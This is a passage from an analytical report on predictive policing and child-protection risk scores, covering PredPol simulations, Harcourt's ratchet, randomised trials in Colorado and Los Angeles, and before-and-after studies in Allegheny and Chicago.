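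Semsar and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected. They measured racial fairness by comparing the average share of police in Black and White neighbourhoods, both on its own and relative to the neighbourhoods' share of crime. They also used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality across individual neighbourhoods, both in police numbers and in police relative to crime. The coefficient is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same amount and approaches 1 when one neighbourhood has everything.

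PredPol did best on average over the 300 days. It was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and the fairest between neighbourhoods in six. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings, and the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six. The month-long map was the least accurate in six settings and the least fair between neighbourhoods in all eight.

The trends were less favourable to PredPol, as the number of settings in which each measure got worse shows:

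| What got worse over the 300 days | PredPol | Month-long map | Longer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Accuracy | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, but the racial gap in police share changed fastest under the month-long map. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city that tested the software for a few months could therefore have good reasons to choose PredPol and later find that its advantage had disappeared.

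The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault alone, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. In the simulations with all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed most often were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. A neighbourhood counted as over-policed if its share of police exceeded its share of crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. In some settings, the racial gap narrowed only because patrols started concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. The gap could have widened again if the simulation had continued past the point of equality.

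Some of PredPol's lead may come from how the simulation counts detections. If two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each, two officers detect an average of 7.5 crimes when they are in the same neighbourhood and ten when they are in different ones. Spreading officers out therefore tends to improve both accuracy and equality between neighbourhoods, and PredPol usually spread them most evenly. In real policing, a second officer in a neighbourhood might add more or fewer detections than the simulation assumes.

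The trends are also hard to attribute to feedback alone, because all eight settings include feedback and real crime patterns changed during the year. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days partly because such changes would have made the cause harder to identify. They also treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same rate of reporting, so the simulation treats any bias already in the records as real differences in crime. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the estimates of the bias's exact size or direction, since the same assumptions applied to all three methods.

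### Harcourt's ratchet

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt described a similar loop in his book *Against Prediction* (2007), before most police forces had prediction software. In the profiling he discusses, the police search members of one group more often because that group offends more. He calls the result a ratchet because the group's share of the people caught keeps growing and exceeds its share of offenders.

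Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* describes a hypothetical city of a million people, 200,000 of whom belong to a minority. 8% of the minority commit an offence, compared with 6% of everyone else, so the minority accounts for 25% of offenders. If the police search 10,000 people at random, they catch 640 offenders, 25% of whom belong to the minority. If they instead carry out 4,000 of the 10,000 searches on the minority, they catch 680 offenders, 47% of whom belong to the minority.

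Suppose the police then direct 47% of their next 10,000 searches at the minority, to match its share of those caught. That share rises to 54%, and to 61% if they repeat the process, though nobody's behaviour has changed. This ratchet effect occurs because the groups offend at different rates and the police treat the results of their own searches as a guide to where offenders are. If both groups offended at 6%, a police force that started with 40% of its searches on the minority would stay at 40%, just as the urn with equal crime stayed at 60 to 40.

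Yoram Margalioth, in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008), objects that the argument rests on two doubtful assumptions. One is that searches deter nobody. If the extra searches reduced the minority's rate of offending from 8% to 6%, its share of those caught would stop rising. The other is that the police would shift their searches gradually, which is an obvious mistake if they want to catch as many offenders as possible. They would catch the most, 800, by searching only the minority from the start. The second objection is fair if a police chief who understands the figures is choosing whom to search. But a force that bases this year's searches on last year's arrests would make the mistake without anyone deciding to, and software retrained on its own results could do the same.

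Harcourt separately claims that profiling can increase crime, but only if the profiled group is less responsive to policing than everyone else. In the same city, if moving 2,000 searches to the minority cut its rate of offending from 8% to 7.5%, that would prevent 1,000 offences. If the majority's rate rose from 6% to 6.3% because its members were less likely to get caught, that would add 2,400. Total crime would rise even though the police would catch more offenders per search. Harcourt (2009), in *Henry Louis Gates, Jr., Racial Profiling, and the Review Committee*, makes clear that the ratchet does not need this condition and can occur even if policing has no effect on offending.

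Evidence on how different groups respond to policing is poor. Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, accepts the mathematics but says that nobody knows how large these responses are in practice. *Against Prediction* acknowledges that police search data cannot precisely settle whether profiling produces a ratchet, because they do not show how often each group actually offends.

### Patrols and budgets

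Each of these simulations fixes the amount of policing. Ensign and colleagues' model has one officer, Harcourt's has 10,000 searches, and the Baltimore simulation has either 40 or 400 officers throughout. The simulations can therefore show police concentrating their attention, but not the police force growing.

The feedback that concentrates patrols could also enlarge the police force if a city based its budget on the number of crimes found. Suppose 100 patrols find 50 crimes, and the city pays for 2.2 patrols next year for every crime found this year. The force then grows to 110 patrols, which find 55 crimes, and then to 121, although crime has not changed. If the city paid for 1.8 patrols per crime found, the force would shrink to 90 and then 81. None of these simulations includes how the city sets its budget. Isaac notes that many agencies adopt predictive policing software to stretch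 limited resources, so some may buy it as an alternative to hiring.

These simulations also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, officers may find less of it in the places they visit most, and the software would then send them elsewhere. The feedback loop is probably strongest for offences such as drug possession, which the police mostly discover themselves, and weaker for burglary, which victims often report.

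A police force can put some people under much heavier surveillance without adding officers. When the force in the urn example sends its officer only to the district with the longer record, district A goes from 60 days of patrol in every 100 to all 100, and district B, which has just as much crime, gets none.

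## Randomised trials of risk scores

Randomised trials can test whether officials follow a prediction, whereas simulations can only show what would happen if they did. In a child protection trial in Colorado, a score seems to have reduced harm to children without increasing the number of investigations. Trials of predictive policing in the 2010s found no clear effect on crime. None of these trials could have detected an agency expanding its control, partly because they were short and partly because of what they compared.

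### A child protection score in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. When someone there reports possible abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. The teams send one for about 30% of reports.

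The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Foster care is a proxy for danger, and it partly reflects the agency's own past decisions. The model was fairly simple. It was trained on about 500,000 past cases and relied mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection. It did not use race or the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the information it used, so the trial tested a new summary of existing records, not the collection of more data.

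When a household first came up, a computer randomly assigned its scores to be shown to the team or hidden, and the assignment stayed the same if someone reported the family again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams did not have to use the scores, but they recorded them in at least 73% of the cases where they could see them.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, counting six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment. The agency's own figures would have been a poor measure, because a team that investigates the wrong families finds less abuse even if just as much is occurring.

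| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

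All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes had a p-value below 0.05, the threshold researchers usually use. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. For injuries, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

An index combining all six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record their plans, shows that Grimon and Mills listed the hospital outcomes in detail in September 2022, after the trial but before the records arrived. They had not specified the index in advance. Other ways of combining the visits also gave reductions, though one had a p-value of 0.10. The share of children with extremely high scores on the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. This result is statistically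 much stronger, but the comparison was not in the plan either. The evidence that the tool reduced harm is therefore reasonably good, but the 21% figure for injuries is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how often people reported the children again or how often the agency placed them in foster care. The trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting even a 15% change in foster placements. Overseers who judged the tool by these figures, which agencies already have, could easily have concluded that it had no effect.

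### Which families the teams investigated

The overall rate of investigation did not change, and teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when teams did not. The investigators did not normally see the scores. When teams had the tool, the children they decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer hospital visits related to harm afterwards.

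Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. With the tool, teams mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes slightly more often in their notes, and nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases. But any score, regardless of its value, might have helped simply by reminding the team to consider the family's past.

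The tool's largest effect on who was investigated was among Black children. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two groups were investigated at about the same rate. Grimon and Mills found no sign that these Black children came to more harm as a result.

However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, less than 4% of the total. The smallest group in this comparison had 23 children, so a different decision about one child would change that group's rate by about 4 percentage points. The estimated fall in investigations across all Black children, 13 percentage points, was imprecise. A sample this small could also miss a considerable increase in harm. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income appeared to shrink too, but this may have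 been chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software error.

### Social workers and the algorithm alone

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided whom to investigate, because state law requires workers to investigate some allegations whatever the score and forbids them to investigate others. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that families whom workers had investigated despite lower scores would have been no worse off without an investigation.

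Even so, children did slightly better when workers made the decision with the tool's help, although the difference could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it.

A county could also let workers decide most cases but require an investigation above a certain score, as Pittsburgh has done with its Allegheny tool. In Colorado this would probably have achieved little, because workers with the tool were already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed help. Among top-scoring children whom teams did not investigate, harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 when they could.

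The study is not fully independent of the tool's builders. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tool and supplied the scores and the random assignments. Vaithianathan also helps lead the research programme that includes the study. The main outcome is less open to their influence because it relies on hospital records from the state's hospital association.

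Grimon and Mills also discuss Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman's (2022) trial of a similar tool in another agency. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was disrupted by the pandemic and was too small to measure effects on harm. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the main result from Colorado.

### Trials of predictive policing

The policing trials tested much simpler software than police forces can use now, so they are mainly of historical interest. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the police built a model that marked blocks with a high chance of a property crime in the next month. For seven months in 2012, three randomly chosen districts used its maps and three similar districts used ordinary hot-spot maps. The research organisation RAND evaluated the trial (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014). Compared with the same months of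 the previous year, property crimes fell by about 40 per district with the model and 24 without it. The difference of 16 has a standard error of about 54, so it is no evidence of an effect, but a trial with six districts could have missed a large one.

The officers' work in Shreveport is more relevant to the claim about expanding control. The programme aimed partly to question more people in the marked blocks, and analysts later added records of these interviews to the maps. In one of the two police commands, officers sent to places at risk of burglary and theft focused on drugs and truancy. These were modest steps towards more data and broader uses. But the hours that officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60% over the trial, as money and volunteers for overtime ran short.

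In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the aftershock algorithm behind PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. On each of 510 days, the researchers randomly chose whether officers received a map from the algorithm or one from a crime analyst. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. In Kent, England, the researchers compared only the forecasts' accuracy and sent no patrols. In Maidstone, the boxes marked by the algorithm contained 9.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% for the analyst's. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%.

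The best-known result from Los Angeles is that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. The trial did not assign that time at random, so randomisation does not directly support the figure. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and a lot of crime could leave them less time to go, so days with more patrol time could have less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. The estimated effect of patrols was about half as large with the analyst's maps, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error.

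Mohler and colleagues also give crime totals for each kind of day, which allow a simpler comparison. In Foothill division, there were 346 burglaries and vehicle crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the average was 8.7 a day with the algorithm's maps and 8.9 with the analyst's. These figures do not show a difference of several per cent, but the samples are too small to rule one out. Five of the paper's seven authors, including two founders of PredPol, held stock in the company.

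The algorithm also selected the same places repeatedly, much more than the analyst did. In Southwest division, 62% of its boxes were in the same place 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. This would make a feedback loop more likely if patrols supplied most of the data, but victims report many of the burglaries and car thefts that this algorithm predicted.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used arrests from the same experiment and found that the share from each ethnic group did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. This is evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the analyst. But both used the same police records, so the comparison would not reveal a bias they shared. Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol.

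*The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) randomly divided 20 police districts into four equal groups. Officers in the first group were only told at roll call where the software predicted crime. The second group also had a marked car to patrol those places, the third had an unmarked car, and the fourth policed as usual without the software. The trial spent three months on property crime and three on violent crime.

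Marked cars reduced property crime in and around the predicted places by an estimated 31%, but this was only about three fewer crimes per district over three months and was not statistically significant. The other approaches had no clear benefit, and neither did marked cars in the violent crime phase. The trial did not test marked cars in places chosen by ordinary methods, so even a clear reduction might have come from the car rather than the software. Taylor, Ratcliffe and Fisher (2020) examined four other designs and found that only one, with larger patrol areas, would have had a good chance of detecting an effect.

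Strong evidence on predictive policing remains scarce. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, cites a 2024 review of 161 studies of place-based prediction, only six of which met the strongest standard of evidence. The criminologist David Weisburd observed that police often adopt programmes on the basis of single studies, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025).

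### Fixed capacity and staff discretion

The Colorado trial is good evidence that a risk score does not inevitably lead an agency to intervene more. The score seems to have helped workers protect children with the same number of investigations, and it may have spared some Black families unnecessary investigations.

But Grimon and Mills suggest that the investigation rate held steady because the teams faced legal, financial and time constraints. American agencies investigate about 50% of reports on average, compared with 30% in this county, so the rate could rise if the county hired more investigators. A team that feared missing a case might then use the score to investigate more families, whereas with a fixed number of investigations it could add one family only by leaving out another.

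The workers also kept their discretion. They saw the score only at the meeting where they decided whether to investigate, and they were trained not to decide by the score alone. Grimon and Mills think the algorithm's limited data may even have helped, because workers understood what information they had that the algorithm lacked. If so, an agency does not always benefit from giving an algorithm more data, which weakens one step in the argument for expansion. But managers could add data, show investigators the score or make high scores binding, and the trial's results would not apply to the resulting system.

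### Why the trials cannot detect growth

Suppose the tool impresses the county's leaders, who hire more investigators during the trial. The new investigators visit households from both groups, so the share of reports investigated rises from 30% to 40% whether or not a team could see the score. Researchers who compare the groups will find no effect on investigations, although the tool caused the whole increase.

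More generally, let g be the growth that the tool causes across the agency and d its effect on decisions about the families whose scores teams can see. The rate is then 30% + g + d for families with the tool and 30% + g for the others. The difference between the two rates is d, whatever the size of g. The agency's yearly totals would show the growth but not its cause. Nothing suggests that the tool caused such growth in Colorado, but even a longer trial of the same kind couldn't detect it.

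The Los Angeles trial has the same problem, because the same police force worked on both kinds of day. In two of the three divisions, officers spent more time in the marked boxes as the trial went on, but the algorithm, the analysts or the attention that came with the experiment could have caused this. In Shreveport and Philadelphia, researchers could in principle have seen some districts grow faster than others, but one police department ran all the districts in each city, so a larger budget or a new database could have affected them all.

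The trials were also short. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months, and each phase in Philadelphia lasted three months. Function creep can take longer than that. Denmark's police DNA database was five years old when parliament extended it to burglars. Researchers were present throughout the trials and had planned who would see the predictions, which may itself discourage function creep.

After the Colorado trial, the county made the tool available for every family, and other agencies have since adopted it. It cost about $280,000 over its first two years and $15,000 a year after that, so running costs are unlikely to limit its use. To find out whether the agencies' control is growing, researchers would have to follow what the agencies did next with their investigations, data and powers, because the spread of a tool that may protect children isn't evidence of growing control.

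### A trial that could test expansion

A trial of expansion would have to randomise whole agencies. Suppose 126 counties want a risk score. Half of them, chosen at random, get it now, and the others wait five years. Within each half, some counties, also chosen at random, get money to hire more investigators. This would show whether a score has a different effect when an agency has spare capacity.

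Researchers would then record:

- the number of investigations per 1,000 children, and how many of them found harm;
- the agency's budget and staff;
- the kinds of data it holds and the other bodies that can search them;
- any new use of the scores or data, and any change in the law that allows it;
- harm to children, from hospital records that the agency doesn't control.

If changes in the investigation rate over five years typically varied between counties by about 20%, this trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in that rate caused by the score. It could detect an extra effect of spare capacity only if that effect were at least about 20%. It would also have about an 80% chance of detecting function creep if, say, 30% of the counties with the score opened their data to immigration officers, compared with 10% of those without it.

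In the RAND report on Shreveport, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood recommend that future trials of predictive policing keep the interventions and the level of effort the same in both groups. That makes sense for testing whether one map is better than another. But in a trial of expansion, agencies would have to be free to change their effort, because that change is one of the things the researchers want to measure.

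Such a trial would be hard to run. If the Colorado result is right, making counties wait five years would leave some children without protection, and some of those counties would probably buy another tool in the meantime. Officials who knew that researchers were counting new uses of the data might also delay those uses until the trial ended. And if the score's success persuaded a state legislature to give every county new powers, powers would grow in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal that effect.

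## Before-and-after studies of risk scores

When agencies adopt a risk score at different times, or only some of their staff can see it, researchers can compare similar cases with and without the score, much as they would in a trial. The comparison is misleading if something else changed at the same time, such as a law or a budget, or if the two groups of cases differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

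Before-and-after studies cover many more cases than the trials did. They suggest that an agency can adopt a risk score without intervening more overall, but that its interventions can shift towards people the authorities already know. This shift is clearest where a high score leads staff to take a further step.

### Maltreatment findings in 121 counties

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) analysed 1,028,074 child maltreatment investigations in 121 counties across eight American states. After an investigation had begun, these counties used a risk score to help staff decide whether to confirm that someone had maltreated the child. Confirmation can lead to anything from family counselling to the removal of the child.

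In 116 of the counties, the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates a child's chance of another confirmed finding within 12 months and flags every child above 50%. After a flag, the caseworker usually examines the evidence in more depth and a supervisor reviews the file separately.

Eiermann matched investigations from the year after a county adopted its tool with investigations from the year before. Matched children lived in the same county and had the same race, sex, type of alleged maltreatment and history of confirmed findings. They were also close in age, and their reports were made in similar months. Eiermann then adjusted for trends over time, local poverty, the agency's funding and the share of children under investigation. Eiermann excluded counties that never adopted a tool from the main comparison because they differed from the others in too many unknown ways.

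| Children under investigation | Change in confirmed findings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.8 |
| White | −0.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Black | −0.8 |
| Hispanic | −1.2 |
| Tenth with the highest risk | +2.1 |

About one in five investigations nationally ends in a confirmed finding, so a fall of 0.8 points is a relative fall of about 4%.

Without access to the real scores, Eiermann estimated each child's risk from age, sex and maltreatment history. An earlier confirmed finding was the strongest predictor. Children in the highest-risk tenth were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance, and Eiermann concludes that confirmed findings rose among poor children. The inference is reasonable, but Eiermann did not estimate the effect on poor children separately.

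The overall fall is less certain than its small margin of error suggests. Eiermann also estimated the change in each tenth of the risk range, and these ten estimates average out to a rise of about 0.3 points. They need not match the overall figure exactly, because Eiermann matched each tenth separately, but they should still average out to a fall. A separate analysis of the weeks just before and after adoption did find a fall, though. The shift from low-risk to high-risk children doesn't depend on which overall figure is right.

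The results by race are also fragile. Eiermann reran the analysis as if each county had adopted its tool a year earlier. Findings among Hispanic children rose by 1.3 points at this false date, so their later fall of 1.2 points may partly be a return to the earlier level. When Eiermann left out the months around adoption, the fall among Black children disappeared. Since most counties in a state adopted the tool together, a change in state policy at the same time could also look like an effect of the score.

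Eiermann found no sign that the tools prevented repeated maltreatment, which was their purpose. Repeat findings within a year rose by 1.3 points after adoption, but they rose by the same amount at the false date, so the tools probably didn't cause the increase.

Effects varied between counties, and Eiermann could not explain the variation by population, poverty, workload or funding. The variation may depend on how staff used the scores, which the data do not include. From late 2018, more places dropped these tools than adopted them, often because they saw little long-term benefit. This is evidence that agencies do not always keep a new source of information about people.

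### Allegheny County's default

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a score at an earlier stage, when staff decide which reports to investigate. It introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool combines birth records with data from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services. It estimates the chance that a court will order a child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. Staff see the highest score of any child in the household, on a scale from 1 to 20.

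If the score is above 17 and a child in the report is 16 or younger, staff see a high-risk notice instead of the score. They must then investigate unless a supervisor approves closing the report. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse whatever the score, so the tool affects only the other reports, which mostly concern neglect.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied 79,725 of these other reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. After the tool was introduced, this gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, the gap fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

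This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as extra staff, cancels out. The result is valid only if the racial gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016, which supports this assumption.

The gap across all reports narrowed sharply in the year the tool arrived, then partly widened again. Among high-scoring reports, the gap fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds, and the improvement lasted. This suggests the default had more influence than the score, because staff could ignore a score without asking anyone.

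The racial gap in removals from home within three months also shrank, by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated this using abuse reports, which the tool could not affect, as a further comparison. The result is significant only at the 10% level. A comparison without the abuse reports gives a similar figure with much stronger statistical support.

The two comparisons differ on how the gap closed. In the simpler comparison, removals rose by about 1.5 points for reports about White children and fell by about 0.4 points for reports about Black children. In the other, removals of White children hardly changed relative to the abuse reports, while removals of Black children fell by about 1.6 points. The tool may therefore have reduced removals of Black children, increased removals of White children, or both.

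Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for errors, counting a report as missed if the county closed it and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed reports fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of all reports about White children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Investigations that were not followed by foster care within six months also became less common overall but more common among the highest-scoring families. The county appears to have moved investigations from families with low and medium scores to those with high scores. Some of those extra investigations may have helped, since a family can receive services without losing a child.

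Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a direct interest in the Allegheny tool because they built it under contract. Both still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data analytics company. Their team also developed the tool that Grimon and Mills tested.

The tool might have affected racial gaps differently if staff had always followed its recommendations. According to the Pulitzer Center, a study found that the tool acting alone, at a comparable overall rate of investigation, would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the other children. The narrower gap in practice is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the county made every score binding.

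### A score that appeared only in the morning

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that divides cases almost as a trial would. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies one in a large county in the western United States. From December 2021, teams that met in the morning to decide which child protection reports to investigate could see a risk score, but afternoon teams could not because of a technical limit in the case management system.

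The overall number of investigations did not change. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to send more of those they pursued to a less intrusive track with no formal investigation. They found no increase for higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time even as more teams consulted the score.

The evidence for these conclusions is weak. Haim and Vaithianathan had about 130,000 records, but their main estimates use only 6,845. Their abstract describes a difference-in-differences comparison, but they later explain that this was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon meetings before the score was introduced. After its introduction, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what the main estimates would suggest. Without figures from before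 the introduction, nobody can tell whether morning teams had always investigated more.

Removals within 75 days were more common where teams had consulted the score (0.36%, or about 16 children) than where they had not (0.13%, or about 10 children). Teams chose when to consult the score, so they may have done so in the more worrying cases.

The way the scores were displayed may have affected teams' decisions. When a report's estimated risk crossed the line from "high" to "very high", its label changed from orange to red, and teams became more likely to investigate it. They became less likely to investigate when the risk crossed from "very low" to "low", and the other two boundaries had no clear effect. With so many comparisons, one or two effects could appear by chance.

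Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could respond to the fading effects by making investigation the default for high-risk reports, unless staff give reasons to override it. A score's small effect can thus become a reason to adopt a stronger rule. Staff would still make the final decision, but the proposal would make Haim's county more like Allegheny, where the default seems to have increased investigations of high-scoring families.

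### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In March 2013, the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people they considered at high risk from gun violence. A statistical model had ranked people by their links to homicide victims. People ranked higher if the police had arrested them with someone who was later killed, or with someone who had such a link. Police staff then reviewed the results and changed some of the names on the list. The model predicted who would become a victim, but the programme aimed to prevent violence both by and against the people on the list.

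*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the listed people with others who had similar arrest records, ages, risk scores and links to homicide victims. Over the next year, the two groups were about equally likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Killings in the city were already falling before the list appeared, and the list did not noticeably speed up the fall. Only 3 of the year's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

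The police did pay listed people more attention. Listed people were 50% more likely to have a contact card, a form on which officers record an encounter, and 39% more likely to have any recorded interaction with the police. Some of this difference may reflect better recording of encounters, because commanders had told officers to contact listed people. Listed people were not significantly more likely to be arrested during the year, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on just 9 arrested people on the list and 5 in the matched group.

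The extra contact did not explain the shooting arrests. The police told Saunders and colleagues that after a shooting, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. If this explains the arrests, the list may have helped solve crimes without preventing any. The data cannot rule out that listed people committed more shootings, though Saunders and colleagues found no sign of this apart from the arrests.

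This looks like function creep within a single year. Police came to treat a prediction that someone might be killed as a reason to suspect that person of shooting someone else. Commanders had wide discretion and little guidance on what to do, and in most districts prevention meant more contact with the people listed. At some management meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain listed people for longer. But this was hardly a determined campaign to expand police power, since more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed did not mention the list.

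*Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, found that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be acquitted of all charges. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for most of the difference. This may be because the police pursued eligible people on weaker evidence, but prosecutors' choices could also have contributed.

The list stayed in use after the pilot, and by 2015 it was in its fourth version. Its developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people became involved in gun violence over 18 months. The newer version also showed commanders the reasons for each person's risk, so they could choose a suitable response. The police stopped using the list in 2019. The 2013 results come from an early model with almost no prevention programme attached. A better model, or real help for the people listed, might have had different results.

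### What the studies counted

A risk score can change who comes into contact with the state without changing how many people do. To test whether an agency is expanding, researchers need the total number of people it investigates, visits or stops. None of these studies measured that total for a whole population, though three measured part of it.

| Study | What the researchers counted | What could have grown unnoticed |
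|---|---|---|
| Eiermann | Confirmed findings among children already under investigation | The number of investigations |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | The share of reports that the county investigated, and removals | The number of reports, and monitoring outside investigations |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Investigations, and the track that teams chose | Other contact with families, such as visits in open cases |
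| Saunders and colleagues | Police contacts with listed people and a comparison group | Contacts with everyone else in Chicago |

The Chicago study has the most direct measure, because its police data included encounters that led to no arrest. But the study cannot show whether officers made their extra visits instead of stopping other people or in addition to those stops.

In Allegheny, the tool's estimated effect on investigations depends on how one adjusts for changes over time. In the raw figures, the share of reports investigated hardly changed for White children and fell by about 4 percentage points for Black children. With an adjustment for each year, it rose by about 2.5 points for White children and fell by 0.8 points for Black children. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes an earlier evaluation in which the share of reports investigated had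 been falling until the county introduced the tool, and then stopped falling. If the share would have kept falling without the tool, then the tool led the county to investigate more reports than it otherwise would have, even though the share held steady.

Difference-in-differences, like the trials, cannot detect growth that affects both groups equally. If the score led Allegheny to investigate more families, and the increase was the same for Black and White families, the racial gap would stay the same.

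The evidence that risk scores shift agencies' attention toward high-risk people is better than the evidence that they increase it overall. Confirmed findings rose among the highest-risk children in Eiermann's counties, investigations rose among high-scoring families in Allegheny, and police contact rose for the people on Chicago's list. In each place, a high score or a listing prompted staff to take a further step, such as a second review, a default investigation or a visit from an officer. In the Colorado trial and in Haim's county, staff received the score only as information, and neither study found more investigations of high-risk families. Five cases are too few to prove that the required response explains the increases, but an agency could test this by keeping the score and removing the default response.

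The shift is towards people with records because the scores are based largely on records. A family with a confirmed finding will usually score higher the next time someone reports it, which makes another close look more likely. This could become a feedback loop like the ones in the policing simulations, with families in place of neighbourhoods. None of the four studies followed people long enough through repeated scores to find out. In Chicago the loop was probably weak at first, because extra police attention would raise scores mainly through new arrests, and listed people did not have significantly more of those. A listed person's score could also rise without a new arrest, if someone the police had once arrested alongside them was later killed.

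## Case reports from welfare and police agencies

Trials and before-and-after studies can measure how a score changes decisions, but they seldom show why an agency wanted the score or what happened to it later. Journalists, auditors and public inquiries have documented both for a few agencies in England, the Netherlands, Australia and the United States. The agencies were trying to prevent abuse, reduce crime or recover money, and several extended their systems beyond what their data or the law supported. Some also abandoned their systems, and any claim that such agencies expand their control has to be consistent with that.

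### Bristol's family database

In November 2014, two trials ended in prison sentences for 13 people who had sexually exploited children in Bristol. A March 2016 review of the case criticised the authorities for reacting to abuse instead of looking for it. Avon and Somerset Police, which covers the city, already had other problems by 2014, according to Wilding and Burgess's 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED. The force had suffered deep budget cuts, its chief constable was suspended, and an official report had found that it failed to follow procedures for protecting some victims of domestic abuse. After that report, the force's head of performance said, "We believe predictive analytics is the solution."

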